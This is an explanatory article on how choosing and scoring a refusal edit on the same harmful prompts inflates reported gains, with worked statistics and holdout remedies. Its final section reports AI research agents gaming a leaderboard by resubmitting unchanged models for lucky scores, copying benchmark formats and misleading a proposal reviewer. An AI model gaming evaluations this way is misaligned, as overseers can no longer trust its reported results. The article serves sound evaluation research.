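# Choosing and scoring a safety edit on the same harmful prompts: how refusal gains are inflated and how holdouts prevent it

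## What a safety edit is and how prompts are used to make and score it

A language model is a program that responds to a written request, called a prompt, with text. Developers train such models to decline certain prompts, such as a request for help with a fraud, and a response that declines is called a refusal. After this training, a model still answers some harmful requests that its developer wanted it to decline. Retraining it from scratch is expensive, so developers also make smaller corrections, called edits. An edit is a change to a trained model's weights or internal activations, or a short fine-tune, that aims to alter one behaviour such as refusal.

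Developers usually make more than one version of a safety edit. They may try dozens on a set of harmful prompts, keep the version that refuses the most, and publish its score on those same prompts. That version was chosen partly because of luck on those particular prompts, so its score tends to overstate how well it will do on others. The remedy is to choose the version using some of the prompts and score it on the rest. This is mostly a matter of statistics, but it also depends on what an edit is and where the scores come from.

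### Three kinds of edit

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, set during training. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each prompt as the text passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model from Meta, has 32 layers.

A safety edit can add a direction to a model's activations without changing its weights. To find the direction, d, the developer runs some harmful and some harmless prompts through the model, averages each group's activations at one layer, and subtracts one average from the other. Whenever the model runs, the edit replaces an activation v with v + αd, where α is the strength. The developer has to choose the layer and the strength with little theory to guide the choice. In *SteeringSafety*, Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) searched every second layer between the 25th and 80th percentile of the model's depth for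 each of their methods. For methods that add a direction, they tried each of these layers with every whole-number strength from −3 to 3. They discarded any pair that changed the model's output on ordinary instructions by more than a fixed limit, then kept the remaining pair with the best validation score.

The strength has no natural unit. In *C-Δθ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared several ways of making small open models refuse more. For this kind of edit, they used a strength of 1.7 at layers 17 to 24 of Llama-3.1-8B and 1,800 at layers 17 to 27 of Google's Gemma-3-4B. A conditional variant adds the direction only when the prompt's activations are similar enough to those of harmful prompts. It also requires choosing the layer at which to check this similarity and the threshold for passing the check.

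Changing selected weights puts the correction in the model file, so nothing extra has to run when people use the model. Kasliwal and colleagues first measured which internal components most separate a refusal from a compliant answer and kept the top 15 or 20%, which made up under 5% of the model's weights. They then trained two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply, changing only the chosen weights. The edit adds a multiple of the difference between the two copies to the original model. This multiple is again a strength, and they tried values from 0.1 to 3 for each model and each category of harm.

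In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) set whole rows of weights to zero. They had to choose what share of the rows to zero, from six values between 0.5 and 10%, and how heavily to protect the rows that the model needs for ordinary language, also from six values. Each combination of model, harm category and method of ranking the rows therefore had at least 36 versions.

A brief fine-tune trains the model a little further on examples of the desired behaviour. Kasliwal and colleagues ran one for comparison, making four passes over about 700 harmful prompts, each paired with a stock refusal. This method has no strength setting, but the experimenter must still choose the examples, the learning rate, the number of passes and which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) to keep.

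A candidate edit is any of the versions a developer compares, which may differ in layer, strength, direction or checkpoint.

### How a refusal rate comes about

To score a candidate, the developer gives it a prompt, records the response, and has a judge label the response as a refusal or not. The judge may be a rule, a classifier or another language model. The refusal rate is the share of harmful prompts that the model declines to answer, as labelled by a stated judge. The judge needs to be stated because judges differ a good deal.

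The crudest judge, string matching, searches the response for stock phrases. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) compared it and five other judges with human labels. The test set had 200 responses to jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals), labelled by three experts, and 100 benign examples. String matching agreed with the human label on 56.0% of the 300. Llama-3-70B, a large language model given a suitable instruction, agreed on 90.7%.

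Those judges had to decide whether a response actually carried out a harmful request, which is harder than deciding whether the model declined. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, audited 21 open models and had two language models classify every response as refusal, safe compliance or unsafe compliance. The two judges' figures correlated at 0.990 for refusals of benign prompts but only 0.356 for unsafe compliance with harmful prompts, and the disagreements were concentrated in hedged and half-helpful responses. Refusals seem easier to count consistently, although the 0.990 comes from benign prompts and half-refusals may be more common on harmful ones. Refusal counts are also less informative, since a response can decline nothing and still be of no use to a criminal.

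Small differences in procedure also change the refusal rate. Kasliwal and colleagues run each response through a small classifier, then pass any response it does not flag to a language model instructed to count a request for missing information as an answer. A response counts as refused if either one flags it. Eswar and colleagues use the same classifier alone. On identical responses, the two-stage judge always gives an equal or higher refusal rate, so the two papers' figures are not directly comparable, even though both use prompts from the same public collection.

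Response length also affects the score. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found in *HarmBench* that the number of tokens (word fragments) a model may generate could shift the measured success of attacks by up to 30% under string matching, and they fixed it at 512. The two editing papers limit responses to 50 and 200 tokens. With a 50-token limit, a model that opens with an apology and then complies could be scored as refusing.

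A model that refuses everything scores 100% on refusing harmful prompts, so developers also report the false refusal rate, the share of benign prompts that the model declines to answer. After the brief fine-tune, six models refused 93 to 100% of harmful prompts across five categories of harm, but they also refused 18.6 to 99.2% of benign ones. Siu and colleagues chose not to benchmark adding a refusal direction, partly on the grounds that it tends to make a model refuse every prompt.

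The false refusal rate can decide which of two edits is better. On crime prompts with Gemma-3-4B, Kasliwal and colleagues got nearly the same refusal rate from adding a direction (90.2%) as from editing selected weights (90.8%), but the false refusal rates were 68.0% and 2.8%. Neither false refusal nor harmful compliance can be inferred from the other, because the two were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.032) across the 21 models that Hasan and Biswas audited. One model, Airavata, refused 40.7% of benign prompts in one benchmark and still complied harmfully with 11.7% of the toxic ones.

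### The common prompt sets

Most published refusal rates come from a few public prompt collections. One is AdvBench, a list of plainly harmful requests that Zou and colleagues released in 2023 along with an attack method. Later collections borrow heavily from it.

HarmBench is larger and more varied, with 510 harmful behaviours: 200 standard requests modelled on AdvBench and similar lists, 100 that ask for copyrighted text, 100 that come with a passage of context, and 110 that come with an image. It is meant to compare attacks and defences on equal terms, and is officially split into 100 validation behaviours and 410 test behaviours. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning an attack or a defence on the test set, or on behaviours "semantically identical" to those in it. They had found several earlier papers that evaluated a method on the same metric it had optimised.

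JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories and, for each, a benign request on the same topic. For example, a request to outline a fake charity for personal gain is paired with a request to describe businesses that have misused charitable donations. Of the harmful behaviours, 55 are original, 18 come from AdvBench, and 27 come from HarmBench and an earlier competition by some of the same people. A developer who chooses an edit on AdvBench and then reports results on JailbreakBench may therefore be scoring the edit partly on prompts used to choose it. The set also includes the 300 examples from the comparison of judges. Chao and colleagues report about 95% agreement among their experts, though *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026), a review of thirteen prompt collections, notes that there is no per-prompt measure of this agreement.

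Two other sets mainly measure false refusal. *XSTest* (2023) contains 250 safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, written by hand to sound alarming (the standard example is "kill a Python process"). It also contains 200 unsafe counterparts that differ by as few words as possible. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that complies with everything would get a perfect score. They are not a full test of safety, and the paper does not present them as one.

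*OR-Bench* (2024) is much larger, with some 80,000 prompts that models are apt to refuse without good reason. Its hard subset is a random sample of 1,000 prompts from those that at least three of a panel of large models rejected. This selection makes the subset a severe test, and the paper warns that scores on it overstate how often models refuse in ordinary use and that some of its prompts may be toxic or debatable.

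The choice of benign prompts changes how an edit is judged. With Eswar and colleagues' best hate and crime edits, Llama-3.1-8B refused at most 8% of the benign prompts that matched their harmful ones. On the hard subset of OR-Bench, its refusal rate rose from about 30% before editing to between 57 and 88% after.

### What a prompt can be used for

A developer can use prompts in three ways. Fitting prompts are used to compute or train the edit, such as the harmful and harmless examples used to compute a direction, or the 700 examples used in the brief fine-tune. Selection prompts are used to compare candidate edits and choose one. Reporting prompts are used to produce the score reported as the result. The same prompt can be used in two or all three of these ways.

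Machine learning researchers know to keep fitting prompts separate from reporting prompts. Reusing selection prompts is easier to overlook, because the edit never trains on them and they can seem unused. Eswar and colleagues fit each edit on 64 matched pairs of prompts from a training split, then score it on 500 harmful and 500 benign prompts from a separate test split. They choose the version that refuses the most harmful prompts, provided that it refuses at most 10% of the benign ones and stays within a limit on damage to the model's general fluency. They report that version's refusal rate and describe the reported figures as the best of the grid. The harmful prompts are therefore used for both selection and reporting, as are the benign ones, since a version has to stay under the false refusal cap to be eligible. The paper also scores its edits on other benchmarks that played no part in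 the choice.

Kasliwal and colleagues are less clear. They say they tuned every method on held-out validation prompts, but they describe dividing the 1,200 prompts in each category into only two sets, 700 for training and 500 for testing.

HarmBench has two parts to keep selection and reporting separate, but this works only if researchers respect the division. The most widely used jailbreak benchmarks publish their prompts and judges so that others can reproduce the results. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) points out that developers can then train against those prompts and optimise against those judges, which raises scores without making a model more robust.

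### An invented example

Suppose a model refuses 80 of 100 harmful prompts, and a team wants it to refuse more. The team computes a refusal direction from other prompts, tries it at 8 layers and 5 strengths, and scores the resulting 40 candidate edits on the 100 prompts. The best candidate refuses 91, so the team reports a gain of 11 percentage points, measured on the same prompts it used to choose the edit.

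Both versions of the model answered the same prompts, so the results fall into a table of four cells.

| Invented example | Edited model refuses | Edited model answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model refuses | 78 | 2 | 80 |
| Unedited model answers | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Total | 91 | 9 | 100 |

On 85 prompts the edit made no difference to the label. The other 15 are discordant prompts, on which the edited and unedited models get different labels, and the whole estimate of the gain rests on them. Write b for the prompts that the model newly refuses (13), c for those that it newly answers (2), and n for the total (100). The paired change in the refusal rate is

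(b − c)/n = (13 − 2)/100 = 0.11.

The standard error says how far such a figure would typically wander if the team drew a fresh 100 prompts of the same kind. To get it, score each prompt +1 if newly refused, −1 if newly answered and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is (b − c)/n. The average of their squares is (b + c)/n, because +1 and −1 both square to 1. The variance of a single score is the second average minus the square of the first, and dividing by n and taking the square root gives

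standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(15 − 1.21) / 100 ≈ 0.037,

or 3.7 points. Had the team ignored the pairing and treated 80% and 91% as results from two separate batches of prompts, it would have arrived at 4.9 points. Pairing helps because most prompts get the same label both times, and their difficulty cancels out.

The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, which gives a gain of between 3.7 and 18.3 points. The approximation is rough with only 15 discordant prompts, and it assumes that the 100 prompts are independent, which would be false if some were near-duplicates. Still, the interval excludes zero, and many readers would take it as good evidence that the edit works.

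Published intervals often account only for sampling error. Eswar and colleagues report 95% intervals for their refusal rates, extending at most 4.4 points to either side with 500 prompts, and note that these leave out bias in the judge and variation between runs. The invented team's formula has the same limit. It uses only b, c and n, so it would give the same interval, 3.7 to 18.3, if the team had built a single edit and scored it once. But the team scored 40 edits and kept the one with the highest score, so the interval may not be reliable.

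## Why the best score overstates the gain, and by how much

The hypothetical team picked the edit with the highest score, so that score overstates the edit's true gain on average. The size of the overstatement depends on how many candidates the team compared, how many prompts it used, and how much the candidates really differ.

### Which prompts the 91% describes

Suppose the model uses deterministic decoding, meaning it always outputs the most probable next token and so gives the same response to the same prompt. The edited model then refuses the same 91 of the team's 100 prompts on every run. Apart from mistakes by the judge, 91 is the exact number of refusals on those 100 prompts, even though the team compared 40 candidates.

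If the 100 prompts are ones that users have reported, and the developer only wants the model to stop answering those exact prompts, it can count how many the model now refuses. But people usually read a refusal rate as a claim about harmful requests in general. The estimand, the quantity that a study tries to estimate, is then the refusal rate over a population of prompts from which the 100 are a sample.

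Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, define the true value of a result as its average over independent replication datasets. An edit's true refusal rate is therefore its average score over many new sets of 100 prompts, each collected in the same way as the original set. Optimism is how far, on average, the chosen edit's score on the prompts used to select it exceeds its true refusal rate.

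The population is partly hypothetical, because nobody draws benchmark prompts at random. People write them or copy them from older lists, so "prompts of the same kind" can only mean prompts that the same people would have produced by the same method. Real users' requests may be quite different, so the edit may do worse on them. An edit chosen in advance would have this problem too, so it is separate from optimism.

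If the model samples its tokens at random, a candidate may refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next, which adds a second source of luck. Running the winner again on the same prompts would remove this luck, but not the luck that comes from which prompts were used.

### Why the highest score is too high

Let μᵢ be the true gain of candidate i, and let xᵢ be its measured gain on the selection prompts. Then

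xᵢ = μᵢ + zᵢ,

where zᵢ is noise. It is positive when the sample happens to contain more than the usual share of prompts that this candidate fixes. For a candidate named in advance, the noise averages zero over many samples, so the score is right on average.

Now let the team choose the candidate with the highest score, and call it T. The highest score is at least as high as the score of the candidate that is truly best, whichever that is. On average, therefore, the highest score is at least the true gain of the best candidate. The true gain of the chosen candidate can't be more than that. So

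average of x_T ≥ largest μᵢ ≥ average of μ_T.

Optimism is the difference between the two ends, so it is never negative. It is zero only if noise never changes which candidate wins.

Suppose two edits have no effect, and each is equally likely to score 3 points too high or 3 points too low, independently of the other. The higher of the two scores is +3 three times in four and −3 one time in four, so on average it overstates the true gain of zero by 1.5 points.

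For m equally good candidates whose noise is independent and roughly normal, with standard deviation s, the optimism is s times the expected maximum of m standard normal draws. This expected maximum is 0.56 for two candidates, 1.54 for 10, 2.16 for 40 and 2.97 for 400. There is no simple formula for it, but there is a simple upper limit on the optimism:

optimism ≤ s√(2 ln m),

where ln is the natural logarithm. To derive it, take any positive number t. Because the exponential curve bends upwards, exp(t × average of the largest z) is at most the average of exp(t × largest z). That in turn is at most the sum of the averages of exp(t × zᵢ) over all the candidates, which for normal noise is m × exp(t²s²/2). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

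average of the largest z ≤ (ln m)/t + ts²/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln m)/s, where it equals s√(2 ln m). This argument does not require the candidates' noise to be independent, so the limit also holds when chance tends to raise their scores on the same prompts.

### How large the phantom gain is

Suppose that all 40 of the invented team's candidates are useless. None changes the true refusal rate, but each changes the label on 12% of prompts, half of them from answered to refused and half the other way. (The winner in the example changed 15%.) Score each prompt +1, −1 or 0 as before. The average is zero and the variance is 0.12, so with 100 prompts

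s = √(0.12/100) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 points. Multiplying by 2.16 gives about 7.5 points. A team with 40 worthless edits would on average report a gain of 7.5 points.

The usual 95% interval would often fail to show that the best score is inflated. For one useless edit, the chance that the whole interval lies above zero is about 2.5%. For the best of 40 independent useless edits, it is 1 − 0.975⁴⁰, or about 64%. In a milder example from Russo and Zou, an analyst who tests five nonexistent effects at the 5% level and reports the most significant one makes a false discovery 23% of the time.

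The 7.5-point figure assumes that the candidates' noise is independent, which is pessimistic. All 40 candidates answer the same prompts, and two edits that differ slightly in strength will probably change many of the same labels. If the sample happens to suit every candidate, all the scores rise together without changing which one wins. Picking the best score therefore adds optimism only through luck that the candidates don't share. If every pair of candidates has noise with correlation ρ, the optimism is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 reduces it from 7.5 points to 5.3. The team could estimate the correlation from its own records, because it has a label for every candidate on every prompt.

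The table gives the optimism in percentage points for invented candidates that are all useless, each with 12% discordant prompts.

| Candidates (m) | 100 prompts, independent noise | 100 prompts, correlation 0.5 | 100 prompts, upper limit | 400 prompts, independent noise | 400 prompts, correlation 0.5 | 400 prompts, upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 3.8 | 7.4 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 3.7 |
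| 40 | 7.5 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 3.7 | 2.6 | 4.7 |
| 400 | 10.3 | 7.3 | 12.0 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 6.0 |

These figures treat the noise as normal, which is only approximate when each score depends on about a dozen discordant prompts.

The first few candidates add most of the optimism. With 100 prompts, going from one candidate to 10 adds 5.3 points, while going from 40 to 400 adds only 2.8. A team that cuts its grid from 40 candidates to 10 therefore still has most of the optimism. Adding prompts reduces it more predictably, but halving it takes four times as many. Getting it down to one point with 40 useless and independent candidates would take about 5,600 prompts, 11 times as many as HarmBench has.

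### When the inflation is small

The calculation so far assumes that the candidates are tied. If one is truly better, luck has less say in which one wins. For two candidates with a true gap of δ and independent noise, the optimism is exactly

√2 × s × φ(δ / (√2 × s)),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve. With 100 prompts and s at 3.5 points, this gives 2.0 points when the two are tied, 1.2 when the gap is 5 points, and 0.2 when it is 10.

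Russo and Zou simulated the same effect with 1,000 candidates, all but one of which had a true value of zero. The bias in the winning score fell as they raised the remaining candidate's true value from one to four standard deviations of the noise.

With many candidates, though, the lead has to be large. Suppose that one of the invented team's 40 candidates truly adds 10 points and the other 39 add nothing, with the same independent noise as before. The good candidate has to beat the luckiest of the other 39, which scores about 7.4 points on average, and it does so about three times in four. The winning score averages 10.6 points and the winner's true gain averages 7.5, so the optimism is 3.1.

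The team's result, a gain of 11 points, fits this case well. But 40 useless candidates with independent noise would also produce a best score of 11 or more about one time in twenty, and more often if each changed 15% of the labels. The best score alone doesn't show which case the team is in. Subtracting 7.5 points from the 11 would be too large a correction if one candidate really is ahead, which is one reason correcting a score afterwards is harder than holding out some prompts. The other 39 scores would help distinguish the two cases, but papers that report only the best score from a grid leave them out.

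### Choosing an edit and fitting an edit

So far, the team has computed its edits from other prompts and used the 100 only to choose among the edits. If it had also computed the edits from those 100, the inflation could be much worse. A brief fine-tune on 100 harmful prompts, each paired with a refusal, may teach the model to refuse those prompts in particular. A refusal rate of 100% on them would be very weak evidence that the model refuses other harmful prompts.

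Fitting is riskier because it can adapt to the sample in many more ways. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues illustrate this in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009). Just as a straight line can always separate two points on a plane, a flat boundary in 100 dimensions can perfectly separate 100 points into two groups, even if both groups come from the same distribution. The activations at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B have 4,096 dimensions, so a direction optimised to separate 100 prompts could do so even if the groups did not really differ. Subtracting one group's average from the other's is less flexible and should overfit less, but the resulting direction still depends on the prompts in the sample.

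A result in Russo and Zou gives a sense of the difference in scale. It limits how far a classifier's error rate on its training labels can fall below its true error rate, on average. With 100 examples, the limit is 13.6 percentage points if the analyst picks one of 40 fixed classifiers. If the analyst fits a linear classifier with 100 adjustable numbers, the limit is 71 points, which rules out almost nothing. (The first figure is higher than the 9.4 in the table because it concerns a raw error rate, and allows for the most noise that such a rate can have.)

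Choosing among enough options can bias a score as much as fitting can. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this with brain scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while doing one of two tasks. They used all of the data to select voxels, the small cubes that make up a scan, whose activity differed between conditions, before dividing the data into a training half and a test half. A simple classifier then appeared to identify both the kind of object and the task with over 90% accuracy. The same procedure gave equivalent accuracy on random numbers.

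With voxels selected using independent data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% and stayed significant. The original analysis had split the data cleanly into training and test halves, but only after using both halves to select the voxels.

Some safety edits involve a selection of this kind. Kasliwal and colleagues, for example, rank internal components to decide which weights to edit. The prompts used for the ranking should count as fitting prompts, even though the ranking happens before any training, because it picks one subset of components out of a very large number of possible subsets.

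Kriegeskorte and colleagues call this practice double dipping. They read all 134 relevant brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found it in 57. Another 20 gave too little detail to tell. They didn't conclude that the main claims of the 57 papers were wrong, since the distortion may often be small and a paper's main claim may not depend on the affected analysis. The same caution applies to published safety edits.

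The distortion can also affect measures that weren't used for selection. In a simulation, Kriegeskorte and colleagues created a brain region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in condition D. They located the region by selecting voxels that were more active in A than in D, then used the same data to test whether A and B differed. The difference was significant in 20 of 100 runs, when about 5 would be expected by chance. The selection had favored voxels whose measured activity in A was raised by noise, and the same noise biased the comparison with B.

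The false refusal rate of a safety edit can be biased too. If a team discards every candidate above some limit on false refusals, it will keep some that got under the limit by luck, so the measured rates of the remaining candidates will be too low on average. The false refusal rate has no such bias if the team chooses on harmful prompts alone and measures false refusal on an unrelated set of benign prompts, because luck on the first set doesn't predict luck on the second. The rate may still be biased if the benign prompts were written to match the harmful ones topic by topic, as in JailbreakBench.

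### Searches that build on earlier scores

Developers don't always fix a grid of 40 candidates in advance. They may try a few layers, look at the scores, adjust the strength at the most promising layer, combine two directions, and carry on until the score stops improving. Russo and Zou prove a limit that covers searches like this, however informal:

|average of (x_T − μ_T)| ≤ s√(2I).

Here I is the mutual information between the scores and the choice, computed with natural logarithms. It measures how strongly the choice depends on this particular sample's scores. If the team chooses without using these scores, for example by using separate prompts, both I and the bias are zero. If it takes the highest of m tied scores, I is ln m, and the formula becomes the earlier limit, s√(2 ln m).

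When one candidate is clearly ahead, the choice depends little on the sample, so I is smaller. In the invented case with one good candidate among 40, I is about 1.5, compared with 3.7 when all 40 are tied. This lowers the limit on optimism from 9.4 points to 6.0. The actual optimism with one good candidate was 3.1 points.

In an informal search, a developer who counts only the versions they scored can undercount the candidates. Russo and Zou describe an analyst, Bob, who looks at some plots before deciding which of three changes in weight to study, and then reports the gene most strongly correlated with it. Bob calculates correlations for only that change, but the other two still count because different data could have led him to choose them.

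Suppose a developer makes 20 yes-or-no decisions in a row while building an edit, and settles each by checking which option scores higher on the same 100 prompts. The developer makes only 20 comparisons, but the search could have ended at any of 2²⁰ edits, or about a million. The natural logarithm of that number is 13.9, so with s at 3.5 points, the limit on the optimism is about 18 points.

The optimism can be far below the limit of 18 points, but Russo and Zou give an example, taken from earlier work on adaptive data analysis, in which it grows quickly. An analyst measures k unrelated quantities that are pure noise, then combines them, weighting each by its score. The chance gains add up, so the error grows in proportion to s√k, whereas picking the best of the k would keep it below s√(2 ln k). With k at 40 and s at 3.5 points, the combination would show a false gain of about 22 points.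 The invented model already refuses 80% of the prompts, so it could gain at most 20.

A developer who merges every small adjustment that raised the score does something similar. The effects of edits on refusals probably don't add up as neatly as in this example, so the inflation should usually be smaller, but there is no general way to calculate how much smaller.

Russo and Zou also show that adding random noise to each score before the developer sees it can slow the growth of the error from k^(1/2) to k^(1/4). But the noise also makes each score a less accurate guide to what to try next.

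### Why the top scorer can still be the right choice

The top-scoring edit can still be the right choice even if its score is inflated. In the invented case with one good candidate among 40, choosing the top scorer gives an average true gain of 7.5 points, compared with 0.25 for choosing at random. The team should probably use the edit that scored 91 unless it has a separate reason to prefer another, but it shouldn't report 91 as that edit's refusal rate.

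In *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, Cawley and Talbot (2010) discuss machine learning in general and distinguish between choosing a model and estimating its performance. Choosing well requires scores that rank the candidates in roughly the right order. Adding 10 points to every score would not change that order, but variance, meaning how much the scores change from one sample to another, can. Cawley and Talbot tuned two settings of a classifier on each of 100 small validation sets. The chosen settings usually worked well on new data, but their validation error was much too low to be a good estimate of performance. When they increased the validation sets from 64 examples to 256, the chosen settings clustered more closely around the best ones.

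With enough settings to tune, picking the highest score can lead to a worse choice. Cawley and Talbot compared two versions of a classifier on 13 datasets. One had a single scale setting for all input variables, while the other had a separate setting for each. The second version can do everything the first can, so with perfect tuning it could never be worse. It got the better selection score on 11 datasets, yet the simpler version had the lower average error on new data on 10. On a heart disease dataset, the error rates on new data were 16.7% for the simpler version and 22.8% for the more flexible one. Developers who keep enlarging a grid of candidate edits may likewise end up with a worse edit that has a higher score.

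Cawley and Talbot also measured the bias that results when researchers tune a classifier once on all of the data and then test it on parts of the same data. The reported error was too low on all 13 datasets, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. This is much less than 7.5 points, but they tuned only two settings, and most of the datasets had several hundred examples or more. In many cases the bias was still about as large as the difference between competing methods.

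This inflation matters when a paper compares several kinds of edit. If one method has 40 candidates and another has a single version, and both are scored on the same 100 prompts, the first could have an advantage of up to 7.5 points in the useless-candidate case. Knowing that published scores tend to be too high doesn't help a reader much here, because the amount of inflation varies. In a related test, Cawley and Talbot found that a biased procedure favoured some classifiers more than others, and that it most favoured the least reliable ways of choosing settings.

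Some candidates in a grid may be noisier than others. With 100 prompts, the measured gain of a useless edit has a standard deviation of 5.5 points if the edit changes 30% of the labels, but only 2.2 points if it changes 5%. The highest-scoring useless edit will therefore tend to be one that changes the model's behaviour a lot. If two edits score about the same, this is a reason to prefer the one that changes fewer labels.

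Finally, the top scorer may have won because of an error that would recur on any set of prompts. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, study organisations that use a predictive model both to choose a policy and to estimate its benefits. They simulated the placement of refugees in cities so that no policy could improve on random placement, yet a standard evaluation reported employment gains of around 60%. Splitting the data removes the part of this error due to chance, but they show that a large false gain can remain when the evaluation model is biased.

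A judge can cause the same problem for a safety edit. If it counts an apology followed by compliance as a refusal, a search over many candidates is likely to favour edits that make the model apologise and then comply. Those edits would score just as well on new prompts with the same judge. To find the problem, someone would have to read some responses or use a judge that makes different mistakes.

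## What experiments show about the inflation

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that resembles the invented team's search on a much larger scale. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents look for ways to correct ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and compliance with jailbreaks, in small open models. The agents proposed 1,601 training methods, including 152 for jailbreaks. The best of the jailbreak methods closed 67% of the distance between the original model's score and a perfect score.

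That 67% is the highest of many noisy scores, so it is probably too high. The study tested the winning methods on prompts that the agents never scored against, and the results suggest that the methods had a real effect, but it is much harder to work out how much of the 67% was luck.

### How the agents searched

For each kind of misbehaviour, five Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had tried, wrote up a new method, and trained the target model with it for about 30 minutes on one GPU. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result on a leaderboard that all five could read. For jailbreaks, the target model was Phi-4-mini, a Microsoft model with 3.8 billion weights. The jailbreak methods combined short fine-tunes with changes to a refusal direction, so each trained model is a candidate edit.

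On each benchmark, the score is the share of the headroom that a method closes:

share closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score).

The hypothetical team's winner gains 11 of the 20 available points, or 55% of the headroom. With 40 worthless edits, luck alone would produce a gain of 7.5 points, or 37.5% of the headroom. When the original model already does well, measuring gains as a share of headroom makes both real and chance gains look large.

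The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks (the kth root of the product of the shares, for k benchmarks). A method that improves only some of the benchmarks scores zero overall.

For jailbreaks, the agents were scored on HarmBench and two versions of JailbreakBench. These benchmarks wrapped the harmful requests in a machine-generated suffix, a role-play persona or a rewording. The paper calls them the hill-climbing benchmarks, and their prompts are selection prompts. Benchmarks across the study had about 200 test examples on average.

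Chen and colleagues also kept one benchmark hidden for each kind of misbehaviour. For jailbreaks it was StrongREJECT, a separate collection of harmful requests with its own grading rubric and an unfamiliar type of attack. File permissions stopped the agents from reading it. The researchers then took the top three methods on the leaderboard and picked the one with the best hidden score for further testing. The hidden prompts were therefore also used for selection, but among only three candidates. If the three were equally good, the winner's hidden score would overstate its true performance by about 0.85 standard deviations of the noise, on average.

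The last test used Petri, an open-source auditing tool. One language model, the auditor, invents a scenario and converses with the target, and a judge rates the target's worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. In the jailbreak audit, the auditor sends a clearly harmful request in a disguise it invents. Nobody used Petri scores to choose the methods in the main experiment, so its scenarios come closest to true reporting prompts.

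### How much of the 67% could be luck

The paper goes too far when it argues that an agent never sees any test examples, "so it cannot overfit a benchmark". Russo and Zou's limit applies to any choice that depends on the scores, whether or not anyone has read the prompts. The same paper concedes this when it compares the agents with human researchers, describing the agents' figure as the best of roughly 150 and therefore "biased upwards by taking a maximum over noisy evaluations".

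A hypothetical calculation gives a rough size for the inflation. Suppose Phi-4-mini started at 50% on each of three benchmarks with 200 prompts each, and all 152 methods were equally good. A score near 50% has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, which is 7 points of headroom because only 50 points are available. Averaging over three benchmarks reduces this to about 4. The best of 152 independent scores would be too high by about 2.65 standard deviations, or 11 points of headroom. The methods actually differed in quality, which should make the true figure smaller, but a higher starting score could make it larger.

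A difference of 11 points could easily determine which of the leading methods came first, but it would not change the comparison with people. Chen and colleagues asked 28 safety researchers for ideas, and the best of their seven jailbreak ideas closed 10% of the headroom. That comparison was already lopsided because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score.

Repeating the whole search doesn't remove the bias. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 82% of the headroom on deception in one run and 85% on average over several. Each run's figure is the best of many scores, so the average is also too high.

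The hidden benchmarks give better evidence. For all ten kinds of misbehaviour, the top method on the leaderboard, before anyone had chosen among the top three, beat the original model on the hidden benchmark. If the winners had no real effect, each would have had about an even chance of beating the original model, and all ten would have done so about one time in a thousand. Under Petri, the chosen methods also did better than the original models in almost every comparison.

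So the methods had some value, but the hidden scores don't measure the inflation. On jailbreaks, the hidden benchmark uses different requests, a different attack and a different judge. Even if luck played no part, a method could close 67% of the headroom on one set and 40% on the other because the second set is harder.

In a further test relevant to the top of the leaderboard, Chen and colleagues ran Petri on four methods from different points in the ranking, for deception and for prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in the data a model processes).

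| Petri score (lower is safer) | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Method near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| Method a tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Method near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winning method | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Methods in the middle of the ranking already achieve most of the improvement. On deception, the top-ranked method did no better than the middle-ranked one, with a margin of error of about 0.6 for each. The paper suggests that the benchmarks may provide no more useful information beyond a certain point, that such small models may have little room left to improve, or that improvement may continue steadily but slowly.

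The paper doesn't list luck, but it is another possible explanation, since part of a top method's lead should disappear on any new test. Four methods for each of two problems are too few to tell these explanations apart.

### Luck that the agents went looking for

After the runs, Chen and colleagues used Claude to search the agents' records for cheating, and it flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these, an agent submitted an unchanged model and hoped for a higher score. One agent described this as "a lottery on a fixed-quality model".

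Any gain from such a resubmission is selection bias produced by randomness in the scoring, because the model and the prompts stay the same each time. Ten of the flagged cases involved training data that copied a benchmark's format, and eight involved misleading the program that reviewed proposals (some cases were of more than one kind). Only the resubmissions worked, and one reached the top three on its leaderboard, though none became a method that the paper reports.

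These 26 cases are easy to recognise because the model did not change. An agent that changes one unimportant setting and resubmits gets almost the same chance of a lucky score, but the resubmission looks like ordinary research. Developers who try many nearby strengths of the same edit get similar repeated chances, even if they don't intend to game the score.

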